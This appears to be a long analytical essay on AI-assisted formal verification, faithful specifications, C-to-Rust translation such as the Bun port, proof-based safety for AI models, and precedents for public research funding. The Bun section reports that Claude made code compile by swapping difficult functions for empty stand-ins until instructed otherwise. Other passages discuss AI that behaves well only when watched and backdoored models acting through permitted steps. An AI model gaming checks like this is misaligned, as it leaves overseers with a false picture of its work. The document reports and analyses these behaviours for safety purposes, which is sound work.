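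Results on contest problems are also little evidence of how well a model can verify a kernel or a database, where one function may depend on dozens of others. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including operating systems, storage software and a memory allocator. The average task comes with 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier benchmarks for the same tool. The table shows how four models did with an ordinary coding agent.

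| Model | Release | Tasks proved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | 3.3 minutes | $0.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | 3.7 minutes | $1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | 7.2 minutes | $5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | 15.3 minutes | $13.7 |

Opus's run cost about $11,600, which would pay for 77 hours of a human researcher's time at the $150 an hour Anthropic assumed in its alignment study. Opus also proved 93 per cent of the tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code was not public when the model was trained, so memorisation doesn't explain the score. Models also completed 33 proofs that the human developers of an operating system project had not yet finished.

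But people had done part of the work in advance. In 460 of the tasks, Yang and colleagues left in the statements of lemmas that the original experts had relied on. When the researchers removed these statements, Opus's success rate on those tasks fell from 92 to 87 per cent. On the hardest project, a controller for software running across many machines, Opus completed only 41 per cent of the proofs, at an average cost of $96 per task.

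In November 2026, Silva and colleagues studied this effect in more detail by removing human-written lemmas, a few at a time, from six verified Rust projects. One example is a short function that checks whether a list is in order and contains no value more than twice. Its proof depends on 17 lemmas, which they used to create 24 levels, from one where the model has to prove a single missing lemma to one where it gets only the function and its specification. Each attempt stopped after four hours or $5 of computing.

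GPT-6 Sol reached the last level in 52 of 60 sampled series, but the researchers estimate that it could reliably solve only 35 per cent of the levels. The two figures come from the same runs and differ because most series are short, while a few long ones contain most of the levels. Sol completed every series with fewer than 50 levels. One theorem from the controller software accounts for 894 of the 2,784 levels in the sample. Its human proof uses 655 lemmas, and Sol reliably got only as far as level 23. The 35 per cent figure is therefore the better guide to how Sol would do at verifying a large system from scratch, while the number of series completed is more relevant to verifying small components.

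The $5 limit was tight, given that Opus had spent $96 per task on hard problems in the earlier study. But the limit doesn't fully explain the failures, because GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, never reached it in the experiment on the longest series and matched Sol's 35 per cent overall. In one project, almost everything depended on three lemmas about how a group of computers keeps a shared record consistent. When Luna failed on the deeper levels, it had proved every lemma except those three.

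Sol's proofs usually differed from the human ones, restating only 11 per cent of the lemmas that the researchers had deleted. This suggests that it wasn't reciting proofs from its training data. Its proofs also tended to repeat more code than the human ones. The repetition doesn't affect whether the checker accepts a proof, but it might make the proof harder for people to update whenever the program changes.

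Zhang and colleagues reported in February 2026 that their model proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems. The previous best result was 27.06 per cent, which GPT-4 achieved on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the improvement is uncertain. The new model is small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, which matters to those that can't send their code to an outside AI company. But it received the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, and proving half of a kernel's theorems doesn't verify the kernel.

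### How far success in mathematics carries over

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), which audits an earlier benchmark, warns that strong results in formal mathematics need not carry over to verified code. EasyProver provides the closest comparison, because Ganguly and colleagues used the same model, tools and checker for mathematics and code. On the established software benchmarks, the skills carried over very well. EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in VERINA and 597 of 600 in NTP4VC, which draws on industrial code, proving 588 of the NTP4VC statements true and nine false. Earlier specialised provers had managed at most 3 per cent of NTP4VC.

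To make a new test, Ganguly and colleagues then had an AI system write Rust solutions to ordinary programming exercises, translated the programs into Lean automatically, and had another AI agent write statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 such statements, or 52.7 per cent, with 30 minutes for each. Its success rate fell from 66.7 per cent on easy exercises to 37.6 per cent on hard ones. People find these exercises much easier than Olympiad problems, and a good programmer would solve most of them easily.

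The binary search shows why the proofs can still be hard. A mathematician can write (low + high)/2 without further justification, but someone proving facts about the translated program has to show that the result of each addition fits in its 32 or 64 bits, that each position lies within its list, and that each loop ends. None of this affects the mathematical answer, but the proof is incomplete without it.

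The drop to 52.7 per cent probably exaggerates the gap between the two fields. The statements were new, whereas some of the competition problems may have been in Claude's training data. Some of the 943 unresolved statements may also be false, because an AI agent wrote them and the automatic search for counterexamples covered only some inputs. The researchers also set a time limit, which a company verifying important software could raise.

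Mathematicians and software developers also need different things from a prover. OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems and publish the results it considered significant. Kernel developers need every obligation proved, because a single unproved one may conceal a bug. If a model had a 99 per cent chance of proving each lemma, and the chances were independent, it would prove all 655 lemmas of the controller theorem about once in 700 tries. It would still save a great deal of labour, because the checker identifies the few lemmas left unproved, and people or further AI attempts can concentrate on those.

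Practitioners describe much the same division of work. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the verification language F*, reports that AI agents have been able to produce hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, says that Claude can complete many complex steps independently but needs a human "project manager".

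The program that let a forged reading through in the blackout example is small and interprets incoming messages. Vest, one of the six projects in the November study, is a library for programs of this type, and GPT-6 Sol proved all ten targets sampled from it without human lemmas, for a total of $16. Current AI could therefore plausibly write the proof for the grid company's program, given a correct specification. Proving the whole control system correct would be much more like proving the controller theorem, with its 655 lemmas.

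## What a proof leaves open, and the problem of existing code

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something the user needs. Suppose an engineer at the grid company wants a routine that sorts alarms by numerical urgency. The engineer specifies only that the output must be in order, with no number larger than the one after it. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The checker would accept the proof, but the operator would never see an alarm.

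Simple fixes to this specification still allow wrong outputs. If the input is 3, 1, 3, a rule that the output must have the same length still allows 0, 0, 0. Adding a rule that the same values must appear still allows 1, 1, 3. The engineer has to require that each value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. Even then the specification sets no time limit, so a routine that takes a week to sort the alarms would still satisfy it.

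Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require every shared element to be in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although an empty list satisfies it.

### What a proof takes for granted

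Engineers usually prove facts about source code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Suppose a C program overwrites a password in memory after its last use. The compiler may detect that nothing reads that memory again and remove the overwriting step to save time, which leaves the password in memory. The rules of C allow this because they don't cover what stays in memory after a program has finished with it.

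Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. In some memory chips, reading one row of cells rapidly can flip bits in a neighbouring row, so a value changes even though no instruction wrote to it. A proof that only one function can alter the mark for authenticated readings doesn't rule out this kind of change.

Such failures have occurred in verified systems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They traced the bugs to assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and found none in the verified protocols. This is good evidence for proofs, and it suggests checking their assumptions for the remaining bugs.

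A program can leak information through its timing even when every answer it gives is right. Suppose a function compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. Engineers can prove that it accepts only the correct password, but a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can work out the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸, about 209 billion. To rule this out, the specification has to cover time as well as answers, and the processor must not add timing leaks of its own. Wallach notes that rewriting all C and C++ code in safe Rust would not stop Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit the timing of a processor's internal shortcuts.

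### Whether AI-written specifications match what people want

If AI writes the proofs, people still have to write the specifications, unless they hand that job to AI too. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains why AI-written specifications are hard to check. Whatever users leave out of their description will probably be missing from the specification as well, so comparing the two won't reveal the omission. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user wants 1, 2, 3, 4 and another wants 1, 3, 4, and only the user can say which is right.

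The most direct test so far is by Wang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026). *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* gave three models written requirements from programming contests together with 1,403 C programs, 903 of which did not meet the requirements. A faithful specification describes what the program ought to do, so verification against it should fail when the program is wrong.

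Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. GPT-5.5, the strongest, did so for 26 per cent. Most of the other specifications contained syntax errors, misstated the requirement or were too complicated to classify. The dangerous cases were the wrong programs that passed, of which there were 33 with GPT-5.5 and 83 with GPT-5.4-mini. In more than half of these cases, the model had copied the program's error into the specification.

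One of the correct programs shows how a specification can copy the code. The task was to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, and the program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it specified that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved this at once. If the programmer had mistakenly written 2n(n + 1) + 1, a specification copied from the code would have passed just as easily. When the model was also given the requirement, its specification described the layers, which was closer to the task, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

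These results probably understate what the models can do, because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning. The automatic sorting of specifications into faithful and unfaithful also agreed only moderately with people's judgement. Feedback from the verifier didn't reliably help. Over repeated repairs, the number of faithful specifications rose for the two weaker models but fell slightly for GPT-5.5.

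Researchers are trying several ways to catch bad specifications. One is to take a correct example, make its output wrong and check whether the specification still accepts it. In the alarm example, the input 3, 1, 3 should produce 1, 3, 3. Replacing that output with an empty list would expose the gap, because the specification would still accept it. Lahiri reports that automated checks of this kind found errors that expert reviewers had missed.

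Another is to ask the user about examples on which candidate programs disagree, since only the user can say what the program should do. In a study of TiCoder, a system that does this, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with it, compared with 40 per cent without it. The sample was small and the tasks came from benchmarks.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes a way to validate specifications without the user. A model formalises the same request separately in two languages, and the system accepts the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch random slips, but it is weaker against a misunderstanding that the model repeats in both languages, and the paper notes that AI errors are often correlated.

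### Three remedies for code already in use

Most of the software that runs a power grid or a hospital has no formal specification. Its authors may have left, and other programs may depend on its quirks. There are three main ways to make it safer.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Approximate cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a proof | The code meets its specification on every input | $800 a line by hand, less with AI | Errors in the specification and false assumptions |
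| Translating C or C++ into Rust | No memory errors, except through code marked unsafe | $1 a line in IFP's plan | Logic errors and accidental changes in behaviour |
| Finding and patching bugs with AI | None beyond the bugs repaired | $3,000 per vulnerability, by IFP's assumption | Every bug that nobody found |

The first figure is the 20 person-years of proof work on seL4, priced at Anthropic's $150 an hour for a researcher. AI has made proofs much cheaper, but somebody still has to decide what old code is supposed to do. If a model infers that from the code, it may copy the bugs, as the contest programs showed. Engineers can avoid the problem by proving only properties that every program should have, such as never reading outside its own memory. They can also start with parsers, the programs that interpret incoming data. Wallach estimates that hand-written parsers are arguably the source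 of 80 per cent of published vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and many parsers have a documented format that engineers can verify them against.

Patching is the quickest remedy because users keep the software they have. According to researchers quoted in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found severe vulnerabilities in heavily tested projects, some of them unnoticed for decades. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge also rewarded automatic patching. But an attacker needs only one unpatched bug. If a program has 20 exploitable bugs and a search independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

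Translation removes a class of bugs without anyone having to find them one by one, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is correct or will keep running. Wallach mentions a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 that began when a Rust program stopped because a value was missing.

### The Great Refactor and TRACTOR

The Great Refactor is IFP's $100 million plan to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030. IFP wants a focused research organization to choose widely used libraries with few maintainers, check that the translations behave like the originals, and persuade users to switch. IFP expects reviewing the translations to take more effort than producing them.

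The government would provide the full $100 million according to the proposal's summary, but $50–75 million over five years according to its detailed recommendations, with companies contributing 30 to 40 per cent of the total, which is a more plausible division.

IFP estimates that the project would save $2 billion. It assumes that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities at a cost of $4.8 million per exploited vulnerability, and that 70 per cent of vulnerabilities involve memory. Each memory vulnerability avoided therefore saves, on average, $3,000 + 0.005 × $4.8 million = $27,000. The saving reaches $2 billion only if the code contains about one vulnerability of any kind per thousand lines. If it contained a tenth as many, the saving would be about $190 million, which is still more than the project's cost, but the project would be much less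 certain to pay for itself.

In a later call for proposals, IFP reported that Herbie Bradley, one of the proposal's two authors, had won grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding a non-profit for this purpose. This is progress towards creating an organisation, but the proposal's goal of 100 million lines is still far off.

DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) is a research programme, whereas the Great Refactor would mostly apply existing tools. Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, had the idea in 2022, and six teams started work in June 2025. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that a team from four universities received $5 million. When Wallach described the first results in 2026, DARPA had tested the teams only on small programs written for the tests, and he thought it was too early to say which approach was winning.

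He thinks translation is hard, and that showing the new program is equivalent to the old one is even harder. Old code often lacks thorough tests, and if the code is the only specification, it is unclear what equivalence should mean. One of his examples is a C program that greets the user by name and can crash if nobody supplies one. A mechanical translation keeps the crash, while a hand-written one prints a greeting with no name. The hand-written version is better software, but it could not be proved strictly equivalent to the original.

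Several groups are working to produce this evidence. In its project *CRISP & CLEAR*, Galois is building a tool to formally verify that translated Rust behaves like the original C. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, is funding a three-year doctoral project at the University of Bristol that will combine AI translation with testing and formal methods. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) names two of Ubuntu's security programs as test cases but contains no commitment to replace them with the Rust translations.

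### What the Bun port showed

The largest published example of AI translation is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. It was written in Zig, another language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in its Claude Code programming tool. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May.

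Sumner, Bun's creator, first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, two others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Claude then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. It made some code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the instructions.

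The main evidence of correctness was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

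The port passed the tests but was not equivalent to the original. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before and broke in the port. In one, a check also updated a list of files. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, but Rust removed it from the version shipped to users, so the list was no longer updated there. In another, Claude left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the new limit.

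The team has fixed all 19, but tests can't show how many remain. Since the merge, automated tools have fed Bun's parsers random inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes. About 4 per cent of the Rust code is in blocks marked unsafe, where the compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory rules. Bun also still depends on large C and C++ libraries.

Sumner works for Anthropic, so the account is a company's description of its own product. Willison (2026) checked one claim independently and found an unreleased version of Bun inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the Rust version was already in use. Sumner also reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the old version and uses far less memory in some tasks.

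IFP's target amounts to about 187 ports of this size. At Bun's price the computing would cost around $31 million, so the budget looks reasonable for translation alone. But Bun had a thorough test suite and an engineer who knew the code well. IFP wants libraries with few maintainers but enough tests to validate a translation, and neglected libraries are the least likely to have those tests. Writing the missing tests, or proving equivalence, may well cost more than the translation.

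### Proving what an AI model will do

All of this concerns ordinary software, so engineers could verify every program around the grid company's AI and still have no proof that its advice is safe. They can sometimes prove facts about an AI model as a mathematical function. In 2017, Katz and colleagues did this for experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Language models are vastly larger, and a proof about which numbers a network will output doesn't show what happens when somebody acts on them.

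*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more ambitious plan, which ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also follows. The plan has three parts: a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

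They first argue that testing is limited because a capable AI may meet situations that nobody tested, or behave well only while people are watching. With a proof, people don't need to know why the AI proposed an action, just as they don't need to trust the author of a machine-checked theorem.

Suppose two parallel lines on the grid can each carry 100 megawatts and the AI proposes sending 60 down each. Both are within their limits, but if one fails, the other must carry 120. A verifier with a model of the grid could require every plan to survive the loss of any one line. It would reject 60 megawatts on each line but accept 50. This kind of check could also stop a backdoored AI from carrying out a series of actions that are each permitted but disastrous together.

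Sceptics object that the proof is about a model of the grid, not the grid itself. In August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed, though each was carrying less than its rated load. The failures contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. A proof that none of the three lines exceeded its rating would have been correct but would not have prevented the failures. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the problem is far worse for the most serious threats from AI, because nobody can model human bodies or societies precisely enough to support strong guarantees.

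Supporters can reply that a world model needn't be exact if its assumptions are cautious. Engineers who aren't sure about the trees could assume that each line carries only 80 megawatts, though they would then send less power. The AI could also hand over to a simpler controller whenever the grid stops behaving as the model predicts. But cautious assumptions help only with dangers that somebody has thought of, and a controller that takes over after a line has failed may act too late.

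The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm if the world model is right, plus the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is one in a million if the model is right, but engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong in a way that matters. They can then claim only that the total probability of harm is at most about 1 per cent. Improving the proof would barely change that figure, so the effort should go into testing the world model.

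The approach therefore looks promising where an AI can take only a limited set of actions and controls a machine that engineers understand well. It looks much weaker for an AI that talks to people, because nobody has a precise definition of manipulation or a reliable model of how a person will respond to a sentence. Even on the grid, a verifier can block dangerous commands that pass through it but can't stop the AI from persuading the operator to switch the line by hand.

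## Research paid for in advance

A government that wants more of this research can pay for it before anyone knows whether it will work, or pay only for results. IFP preferred paying for results in interpretability and hardware, but the Human Genome Project, which it used as its standard of ambition, and most earlier government attempts to make computers more trustworthy were paid for in advance. A funder that pays in advance bears the cost of failure, so it matters a great deal who chooses the projects and who can stop them.

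### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending about $200 million a year on it for up to 15 years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, and the Department of Energy led the work. The department had an interest because Congress had told its predecessors to study genetic damage from radiation, according to the department's *Human Genome Project*. The yearly figures in the department's *Budget* add up to $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003, nearly three quarters of it from NIH.

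In 2003 three managers of the Human Genome Project, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, reported in *The Human Genome Project* that the project had finished more than two years early and cost less than expected. The yearly figures don't settle the claim about cost, because they aren't adjusted for inflation and they include research on other organisms, new technology and ethics. Sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the money.

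The researchers put off sequencing the human genome. The 1988 committee had advised them to wait about five years for cheaper technology, and meanwhile to map landmarks on the chromosomes and study simpler organisms such as yeast. In 1991, according to the National Academies' *Models of Large-Scale Science*, NIH spread its money over about 175 projects that received an average of $312,000 a year. By 1997, halfway through the planned 15 years, the researchers had finished only 3 per cent of the human sequence.

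In 1998 a new sequencing machine went on sale that needed 15 minutes of human attention a day instead of eight hours. The same year, Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, founded the company later named Celera and announced that it would sequence the genome in three years, for an estimated $200–500 million. The public project had already spent $1.9 billion. Collins, who ran NIH's part of it, moved most of the available money to three centres and brought the deadline for a rough draft forward by 18 months. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project announced its finished sequence in April 2003.

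Celera's low price doesn't show that public money was unnecessary. Public grants had helped develop the technology in the new machines, and the leaders of the public project said that the company's analysis had depended on their data. But the competition seems to have sped up the work. Collins and colleagues had learned that attempts to raise a centre's output more than threefold in a year nearly always failed. In 1999 they asked for a tenfold increase within months, and the centres produced the draft on time.

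The agencies published goals in 1990, 1993 and 1998. The table compares some of them with the results.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| A genetic map with 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers by 1994 |
| Capacity to sequence 500 million bases a year at 25 cents each or less | About 1.4 billion a year at about 9 cents each by 2002 |
| 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | About 98%, at the same accuracy, by 2003 |

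Two other centres checked the quality of each centre's work by re-examining randomly chosen files. NIH supported the centres that did well and phased out those that fell behind on output or cost. It could compare the centres because they were all producing the same thing.

The funders also set unusual rules for sharing data. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the project's leaders agreed to put all but the shortest stretches of sequence online within 24 hours. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the idea to biologists studying a small worm, who shared unpublished data to check quality and coordinate their work. Those at the meeting also pledged not to seek patents. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, a few groups worried that their institutions or governments might refuse to comply. Germany, Japan and France had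 to make exceptions to their own policies to stay in the project, because NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. Celera, by contrast, planned to release its raw data only every three months and to sell access to its analysis.

### Why a model is harder to map than a genome

Critics in 1997 knew roughly how long the genome was, so they could complain that only 3 per cent of it was finished. Amodei's figures for a medium-sized Claude model give about the same percentage for features found, but his total is a guess, and researchers don't agree that features are the right thing to count. An agency could pay for a map of a model's features for ten years without knowing whether it was nearly complete.

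Errors in the interpretability map would also be harder to find than errors in a DNA sequence. One sequencing centre can check another's files because correct sequences of the same piece of DNA have the same letters. But two teams that train sparse autoencoders on the same model can get different features, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that either set is right. A contract for an interpretability map therefore couldn't set a meaningful standard such as "99.99 per cent accurate".

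The genome also doesn't go out of date. About 70 per cent of the original reference sequence came from one person, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from NIH's genome institute. Doctors can still compare almost anyone's DNA with it position by position, because people's genomes are nearly identical. Researchers can't compare two separately trained models this way. Some features seem to recur from one model to the next. But developers replace their leading models about once a year or more often, so even a perfect map of last year's model would not show a backdoor that somebody planted in this year's.

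Access is another difference. The genome researchers found most of their DNA donors through newspaper advertisements in Buffalo, New York, but the companies that own the most capable models can refuse to share the weights.

The genome project's leaders decided in advance which part of the genome they would sequence and how accurately, so they knew when to stop. Their 2003 sequence covered 92 per cent of the genome, and other researchers took until 2022 to fill in the last gaps. Interpretability researchers still have to work out what would count as finishing even one part of their work.

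Even a complete map of a model's features might disappoint those who funded it. Opponents of the genome project pointed out that scientists had known the mutation behind sickle cell anaemia for more than 20 years without using that knowledge to develop a treatment. Similarly, an engineer who finds the feature behind a model's bad advice may not know how to remove it without damaging something else.

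None of this rules out a large public programme. In *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, Jensen, Lopresti and colleagues (2025) list the genome project among the challenges with a definite outcome, but also accept challenges without one if researchers can measure progress. An interpretability programme could aim for better detection rates and forecasts every year without promising a complete map of a model.

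### What the genome project left besides a genome

Supporters can also reply that IFP's comparison is about the scale of the effort and what it leaves for others to use, which in the genome's case was as valuable as the sequence. In the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories could sequence about 1,000 bases a day; by January 2000 the project's 20 centres were sequencing 1,000 a second. Public money for DNA microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, helped make possible a new company, Affymetrix. Other biologists could use the data from the day after it was produced, long before the genome was complete.

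A project that misses its goal can still produce valuable tools. In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute started a programme to find viruses that cause cancer in people and develop vaccines against them. The programme found none directly, and a committee harshly criticised the way its officials awarded contracts. But according to the National Academies, its work on the tools of molecular biology helped later researchers who did find such viruses, and others who studied HIV. The Academies add that the programme would probably have received less money if its stated goal had been to develop technology, because neither Congress nor NIH was very receptive to that at the time. This is a practical reason to present tool development as part of a grander goal, though doing so is not very honest.

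This reply is convincing as a case for shared tools. For interpretability, these could include autoencoders and transcoders trained on open models, collections of models with planted faults, and computing time for anyone to test a method. The genome project's early years are a better guide to such a programme than its last five. Researchers would start with small models, as the biologists started with yeast, and put off mapping the largest ones until the methods had improved. The biologists could spend years improving their machines because the genome would still be there, but Amodei feared that interpretability might not be ready before the most dangerous models arrive.

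A public funder of interpretability would also have less power over data than NIH and the Wellcome Trust had. They could insist on daily release because they paid for nearly everything, whereas Anthropic, Google DeepMind and private investors already pay for much of the research in interpretability. A government could require the people it funds to publish their tools and results at once, but to get the same from a company that didn't need its money, it would have to offer something in return, such as a large purchase.

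### SEMATECH and the problem of rivals

SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip makers founded in 1987 after Japanese companies had overtaken them in world sales, is a closer precedent for hardware security. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members roughly matched it with dues based on their chip sales. The matching requirement gave the government some assurance that companies wanted the research.

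SEMATECH built a factory in Austin, Texas, to develop manufacturing methods that all its members could use. But the members didn't want to show their best methods to competitors, so the consortium turned to equipment suppliers and paid to improve and test machines that every member needed to buy. The members could cooperate on this much more easily.

American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s, and in 1994 SEMATECH's board decided to do without federal money after 1996. It is hard to tell how much SEMATECH contributed to the recovery, because a trade agreement with Japan, the success of Intel's processors and new Korean competition for Japanese memory makers also played a part. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership had led companies to cut their own research spending by about 9 per cent, which they took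 as a sign that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. That saving also suggests that the companies had reason to set up such a consortium without a subsidy.

A similar consortium could work on the parts of a secure data centre that everyone buys. Server makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories would all benefit from a standard enclosure, tested tamper sensors and an agreed way to pass coolant and cables through a protected wall. None of them would have to reveal a chip design or a model. IFP uses much the same logic in suggesting that the National Semiconductor Technology Center standardise security fixes among its members.

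SEMATECH is a weaker model for changes to the chips. Its members were rivals, none of which could decide the outcome alone, while Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and could ignore a standard it disliked. It might make more sense to build the consortium around the large buyers, because Nvidia wants their orders. Matched funding also works only for features that the companies want. They would probably pay half the cost of protecting model weights from theft, but not of location checks.

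### The grand challenges of 2003

Computer scientists have tried grand challenges in trustworthy computing before. In November 2003 about 50 experts met in Virginia at a conference that the Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial laboratories, had organised with money from the National Science Foundation. They doubted that industry would pay for the long-term research they wanted, because companies had closed their central laboratories or turned them towards products. The Computing Research Association's *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing* (2006) set these goals:

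- eliminate epidemics of viruses, worms, spam and denial-of-service attacks by 2014;
- make important new systems, such as electronic voting and medical records, highly trustworthy;
- develop accurate ways to measure the risk of cyberattacks;
- give ordinary users security and privacy controls they can understand.

Participants estimated that this would cost $400–600 million over ten years. Twenty years later, the conference's chairs asked them how it had gone, and many answered, "Not a single challenge was met" (DeMillo and Spafford, *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20*, 2024).

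They give several reasons. The participants had not foreseen that cheap mobile devices and cloud computing would multiply the targets, or that cryptocurrency would help extortionists get paid. One version of the voting challenge asked for a system that would count a national election with complete accuracy by 2008, although an American federal election consists of at least 10,000 separate contests under different state and local rules. The participants had also treated epidemic attacks as a problem that researchers could solve permanently.

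The 2006 report compared the first challenge with the eradication of smallpox. But neither that campaign nor the genome project faced opponents who studied the work and designed ways around it, as attackers do with computer defences. The research on IFP's list does, because anyone who hides backdoors in models or opens server cases will adapt to whatever the researchers achieve. Formal verification is partly an exception. A correct proof about a program stays correct however clever the attacker becomes, although the attacker can still look for a false assumption behind it.

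DeMillo and Spafford say that the conference influenced three national reports on research priorities, and that more than half of its leading participants became leaders in the field. They organised it, so they have reason to look for benefits, and many of those people would probably have done well anyway. Progress on the goal of measuring risk has been particularly poor. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) still finds few predictive measures of security that are reliable and repeatable.

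The same book notes that developers have widely adopted languages such as Rust because the languages make them more productive. Formal methods more generally have reached industry only for very specific uses. A grand challenge in verification would therefore need to produce tools that save programmers time, because few will use them for security alone.

### Hoare's verifying compiler

In January 2003 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a challenge much closer to IFP's third one. He wanted a "verifying compiler", which would use mathematical reasoning to check that a program was correct while translating it for the machine. He expected the work to take international teams about 15 years.

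No single funder paid for the project or could direct it. Researchers joined with the grants they had, agreed on shared test problems and compared their tools. In one early exercise, several groups used different tools to check a proof about Mondex, a smart card that held electronic money. Other test problems included a file system and a heart pacemaker.

When the 15 years ended in 2018, programmers still compiled almost all software without a proof that it was correct. But Hoare's challenge had helped create a community with shared problems and regular competitions, and tools such as Dafny now work much as he imagined for anyone willing to write the specifications. The challenge cost very little compared with the genome project, but nobody had the authority to assign the dull work of verifying large programs that people already used.

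### HACMS and the helicopter

DARPA had that authority in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS, 2012 to 2017). It paid teams to build vehicle software that attackers couldn't take over, and paid other experts, called red teams, to try to take it over. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World* (Fisher, 2025) compares the helicopter's software before and after.

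In the original design, a single unverified kernel ran everything on the mission computer, including the camera, the Wi-Fi link and the software that checked whether commands came from the real ground station. Someone who broke in could overwrite the secret keys used for that check, which let an impostor's ground station take control.

The new design ran on the seL4 kernel. The camera and Wi-Fi ran in an isolated compartment on Linux, an unverified operating system, while the keys and command-checking software ran in separate compartments. Other tools checked that parts of the system could exchange messages only by permitted routes, and a verified parser read incoming data. A red team could therefore break into the Linux compartment and be no closer to the flight controls, and the red teams failed to compromise the protected system.

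Their failure doesn't prove that nobody could have succeeded, and Fisher was not a neutral judge, since she directed the DARPA office responsible for this research. But the test was fair in an important respect, because people whose job was to break the system had succeeded against the old version. The result also suggests an approach that takes less work than verifying everything. The engineers used proofs for the small part that kept the other parts separate and left the rest alone.

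HACMS led to a series of DARPA programmes, including TRACTOR, and Fisher says that Amazon Web Services uses formal tools that her office pioneered. Defence contractors have been slower to adopt such tools, and in February 2025 DARPA was still planning pilot projects and a best-practice guide to persuade them. Fisher says Amazon has found that managers are reluctant to invest in security but will invest in performance, and that verified code often runs faster than the code it replaces.

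### Explainable AI

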